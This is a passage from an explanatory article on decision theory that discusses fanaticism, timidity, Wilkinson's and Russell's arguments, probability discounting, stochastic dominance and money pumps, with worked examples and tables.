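Timidity can also make a choice depend on people the chooser will never affect. Suppose a woman wants more happy lives to exist, but would not give up a guaranteed billion for a 99.9 per cent chance of any larger number. She can create lives in our galaxy by choosing X or Y, and a distant galaxy may already contain a billion.

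| | 99.9 per cent chance | 0.1 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy, whatever she does | 1 billion | 0 |
| Lives she adds with X | 1 trillion | 0 |
| Lives she adds with Y | 0 | 1 billion |
| Total with X | 1.001 trillion | 0 |
| Total with Y | 1 billion | 1 billion |

If she counts only the lives she adds, she should choose X, which offers a thousand times as many lives and is 999 times as likely to succeed. But if she also counts the lives in another galaxy, which her choice doesn't affect, Y guarantees a total of a billion and X gives a 99.9 per cent chance of a larger total. She refuses to exchange a certainty for such a chance, so her rule stops her from preferring X. If she knew that galaxy was empty, she would choose X.

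*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) makes a similar case with ancient Egypt. Philosophers had long objected to the theory that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, because it makes the value of having a child today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces the same objection.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

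Wilkinson begins with a donor who has $2,000. Spending it on bednets will certainly save one person from malaria. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist, so it has the higher expected value. Wilkinson shares the intuition that choosing it is absurd, and also considers a finite version for readers who don't believe in infinite value.

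He then gives reasons to distrust the intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. But similar doubts weaken the case against timidity, which also draws on intuitions about extreme numbers, such as the intuition in favour of taking the devil's 694th ticket.

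Wilkinson next argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two things. Either the scale of the prizes can change the verdict, which was Houshalter's objection to a ceiling on utility, or the verdict must be extremely sensitive to small differences in probability, so that a chance just above some level matters enormously and one just below it hardly matters. Many people might accept the first, since they already think that one more holiday matters less after a hundred. It is less comfortable to accept for lives, because the last person saved has as much to lose as the first.

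Wilkinson thinks his strongest argument is the one about the ancient Indus Valley, whose people are even less well known than the Egyptians. If fanaticism is false, some risky plan is no better than a safer one when the chooser knows exactly how many good lives the past contained. But if the chooser is uncertain enough about that number, the risky plan can give a higher chance of reaching every possible total, which makes it better. The chooser therefore prefers the risky plan now, while knowing that historical research would remove that preference whatever it uncovered. Wilkinson questions why the chooser would then need to do the research.

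### Russell's reply

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds the galaxy and Indus Valley arguments instructive but unconvincing. The first seems to rest on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that this principle leads to a contradiction if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* gives a simpler version of the problem. If a coin lands heads, Gamble H creates a number of lives determined by a St Petersburg game. If it lands tails, H creates none. Gamble T is the same with heads and tails swapped, so the two are equally good. Now suppose another copy of H, using the same tosses, is already running in a distant galaxy. The table sorts the possible totals by probability.

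| | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H here and H far away | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| T here and H far away | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

With H in both places, either two identical games run or none do, depending on the coin. With T here, exactly one game runs however the coin lands. The two options give the same probabilities for each total number of lives, except that T gives a one-half chance of two lives where H gives a one-half chance of none. T is therefore better given the distant H, although it was no better on its own. A fanatic who counts lives this way must also let distant lives affect choices.

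The fanatic can reply that this happens only in gambles with infinitely many outcomes, while the timid woman's mistake arises in a table with two columns. Russell accepts that separability might hold only for finite gambles. But he asks what reason could support the restricted principle without also supporting the general one. If distant lives are irrelevant because nobody can affect them, they should be irrelevant however many outcomes the gamble has.

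Russell also describes how someone with bounded utility could keep separability. She could give each galaxy its own ceiling and add the two utilities. The distant galaxy would then contribute the same amount to X and Y, and she could prefer X. But once the distant galaxy was near its ceiling, no further gain there could make up for a large loss here. Moving happy people between galaxies might also make the world better or worse, even if it made no difference to them.

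The Indus Valley argument has a similar fault. Wilkinson assumes that one option can't be better than another now if it would be no better whatever you went on to learn. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg games, and the second always pays one life more than the first would for the same tosses, so it is clearly better. Once you learn the second game's result, whatever it is, you have a finite number of lives, and a fanatic would prefer to play the first game. Wilkinson's assumption then implies that the second game was never better, so fanaticism conflicts with the principle that was supposed to support it.

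In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that the simple version of the Egypt argument has inconsistent premises, but argues that a more careful version survives. The dispute has continued in *Ethics*, which published his original defence of fanaticism and, in January 2025, Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism*. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. He thinks every consistent position is strange, and that fanaticism has lost the elegance that once made its strangeness easier to accept.

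### What else the fanatic must accept

A fanatic, who accepts any bet with a large enough finite payoff, however unlikely, must also accept Pascal's original wager. Suppose a fanatic can have 100 happy years for certain or a one-in-a-trillion chance of eternal life. Fanaticism implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite number of happy years is better than the certain 100. Eternal life is better than any finite number of years, so the same chance of eternal life is also better than the certain 100. This argument applies to any finite life and any ordinary positive probability.

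Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a splendid finite utopia or spend nearly everything looking for infinite value. As fanatics, they choose the search, which sacrifices more than the pleasures of one life that Pascal's unbeliever gave up. Each failure makes them more certain that the search is hopeless, but they continue as long as they aren't completely certain.

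The fanatic also has trouble with St Petersburg games, even if he rejects expected utility. Fanaticism guarantees that for any prize there is a second such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first, a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second, and so on. A gamble that offers the second prize with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4, and so on forever is better than any of its prizes. The fanatic would exchange any result for another chance to play, so he is bound to be disappointed.

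Someone who is only fairly sure that utility has a ceiling may not escape such bets either. Suppose he gives a 99 per cent chance to a theory on which utility is bounded and a 1 per cent chance to one that counts every life equally. If he also handles this doubt by expected utility, and prefers an option whenever it is better on both theories, his overall scale is a weighted sum of the two theories' scales. That sum has no ceiling, because the second theory's scale has none. He could act only on the theory he thinks most likely, but he would then be ignoring a 1 per cent chance of a very serious mistake.

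### Rounding small chances down to zero

Buffon's idea of a threshold has modern defenders. Nicholas Smith proposed in 2014 that people may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, and in 2019 Bradley Monton named the practice "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli. Wilkinson notes that Smith's proposal has two readings. Smith prefers the one on which the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes must lie below the probability of its least likely outcome. This reading cuts off the endless St Petersburg and Pasadena games, but only the other, stricter reading would let Pascal ignore a mugger who offers a single prize.

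Yoaav Isaacs objected in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that Smith's rule can permit large risks for small gains. Suppose a man ignores chances below 1/10,000. Someone will draw one of 20,000 tickets at random. The man is offered 20 dollars to accept being killed if the ticket is one of the first 2,000. He refuses, because the risk is 10 per cent. He is then offered 2,000 separate contracts, each of which pays him one cent and kills him if a different one of those 2,000 tickets is drawn. He considers each contract on its own, ignores the 1/20,000 risk and signs. After signing them all, he has 20 dollars and a 10 per cent risk of death, the same terms he refused.

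He could avoid this by adding up the risks before signing anything, but he would need to know which risks to include. If he considers only today's choices, he can still build up a large risk over a year, as Buffon's man did by ignoring the chance of dying each day. If he considers every long shot he will ever meet, their combined chance may exceed the threshold, and he will then have to consider some of the muggers he wanted to ignore.

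As with Buffon's threshold, the result also depends on how the man describes a single gamble. An even chance of ten happy years covers a huge number of possible lives that differ in details such as meals and conversations, each with a probability below 1/10,000. If the man treats them as separate outcomes, he ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem with "tail discounting", in which he ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The ten happy years then count however finely he describes them, but he still signs the contracts if he judges them one at a time.

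Tail discounting also makes choices depend heavily on the exact threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, a chance slightly above it of one life is at least as good as a chance slightly below it of 10^80 lives. Someone who discounts this way is still nearly a fanatic above the threshold. If utility has no ceiling, they will give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize. Few people who dislike taking such a bet at 0.00001 would find it much better at 0.000011.

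According to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen accepts that discounting tiny probabilities can stop a mugger. Elsewhere she objects that it violates continuity and independence and opens the way to money pumps. Suppose a man has a 1 per cent chance of winning a lottery ticket that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 10 million dollars. His overall chance of the money is 1 in 100,000, which he ignores. A trader offers to make the first prize 100 dollars in cash instead of the ticket. The man values a 1 per cent chance of 100 dollars at one dollar, so he pays 50 cents for the change. If he wins the cash, he can swap it for the ticket. His chance of the 10 million dollars would then be 1 in 1,000, which he does not ignore, so he gives up the cash and pays another 50 dollars to swap. Whether he wins or loses the first draw, he ends up poorer than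 if he had never traded.

A man who foresees the second trade could refuse the first. But if he already holds the chance of 100 dollars, he would pay to prevent the later offer, because he knows he would accept it and now thinks that would be a mistake. He can avoid this only by making a plan and keeping to it after his preferences change, which the median rule also required.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

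Christian Tarsney has proposed a much less demanding theory, which he sets out in *Exceeding expectations*. It requires people to obey stochastic dominance and nothing more. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of success and more likely to reach some level. In symbols, Y dominates X if

P(Y ≥ x) ≥ P(X ≥ x) for every prize x

and the first probability is strictly greater for at least one x.

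For example, suppose X pays 10 dollars if a die shows 1, 2 or 3, while Y pays 10 dollars on a 4 or 5 and 20 dollars on a 6. Otherwise they pay nothing. Both have an even chance of paying at least 10 dollars, but only Y can pay 20, so Y dominates X. X pays more when the die shows a 1, but it doesn't matter which faces pay because all faces are equally likely.

Refusing the mugger gives a better chance of losing nothing, while paying gives a better chance of an enormous prize. Neither option dominates the other, so Tarsney's rule allows both. But the rule seems to allow too much. It would also let a person refuse to pay a dollar for a 99.9 per cent chance of a million, because only refusing makes it certain that they won't lose the dollar.

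Tarsney answers that people choose without knowing how much value the rest of the world contains. Adding a favourable bet to that background uncertainty can raise the chance of reaching every total, in which case taking the bet dominates refusing it. Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument depends on the same result. The background has to be uncertain enough for the bet in question, so ordinary good bets can become compulsory while the wildest ones stay optional. What a person must do therefore depends on remote facts. Russell points out that Tarsney's theory also violates separability, and that its rejection of fanaticism is only partial because it never ranks a safe option above a fanatical one.

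Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that the intuition against fanatical bets, in its most general form, conflicts with the combination of three modest principles: preferences must not run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome can be made better or worse. He argues that people who dislike fanaticism should instead accept incomplete preferences, which permit someone to refuse such a bet but don't require it.

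### Which refusals are consistent

People may refuse an honest one in 10^16 chance of an enormous prize for different reasons. If they all accept those odds, none of them can justify refusing by saying they distrust the mugger.

| Reason for refusing | Axiom it breaks | Money pump |
|---|---|---|
| No prize is worth that much to me | None | No |
| The chance is too small to count | Continuity and independence | Yes, unless I keep to a plan |
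| The median result is a loss | Independence | Yes, unless I keep to a plan |
| I want every trade that leads there, but not the result | Transitivity | Yes |
| I can't say which is better | Completeness | Only if I trade carelessly |

The first refusal, which depends on bounded utility, is consistent. It conflicts only with principles outside the axioms, such as the irrelevance of distant lives or the equal importance of every life. Someone can drop one of those principles without losing money to a trader. But a person who cares about each additional life as much as the last would have to give up something important.

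The last way to refuse such bets is to give up completeness, which many people would find the easiest axiom to drop. Russell describes someone who can't rank a three-day hike against a one-person show, even if the hike comes with a free sticker. She might trade the hike and sticker for the show, then trade the show for the hike alone, losing the sticker for nothing. But she never had to make either trade, and she can avoid the loss by remembering what she has already given up.

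Accepting such bets doesn't guarantee protection from exploitation by traders either. The ticket holder in Russell and Isaacs's example has unbounded utility and would gladly pay for a one in 10^16 chance of enough happy lives, but she is vulnerable to a money pump too.
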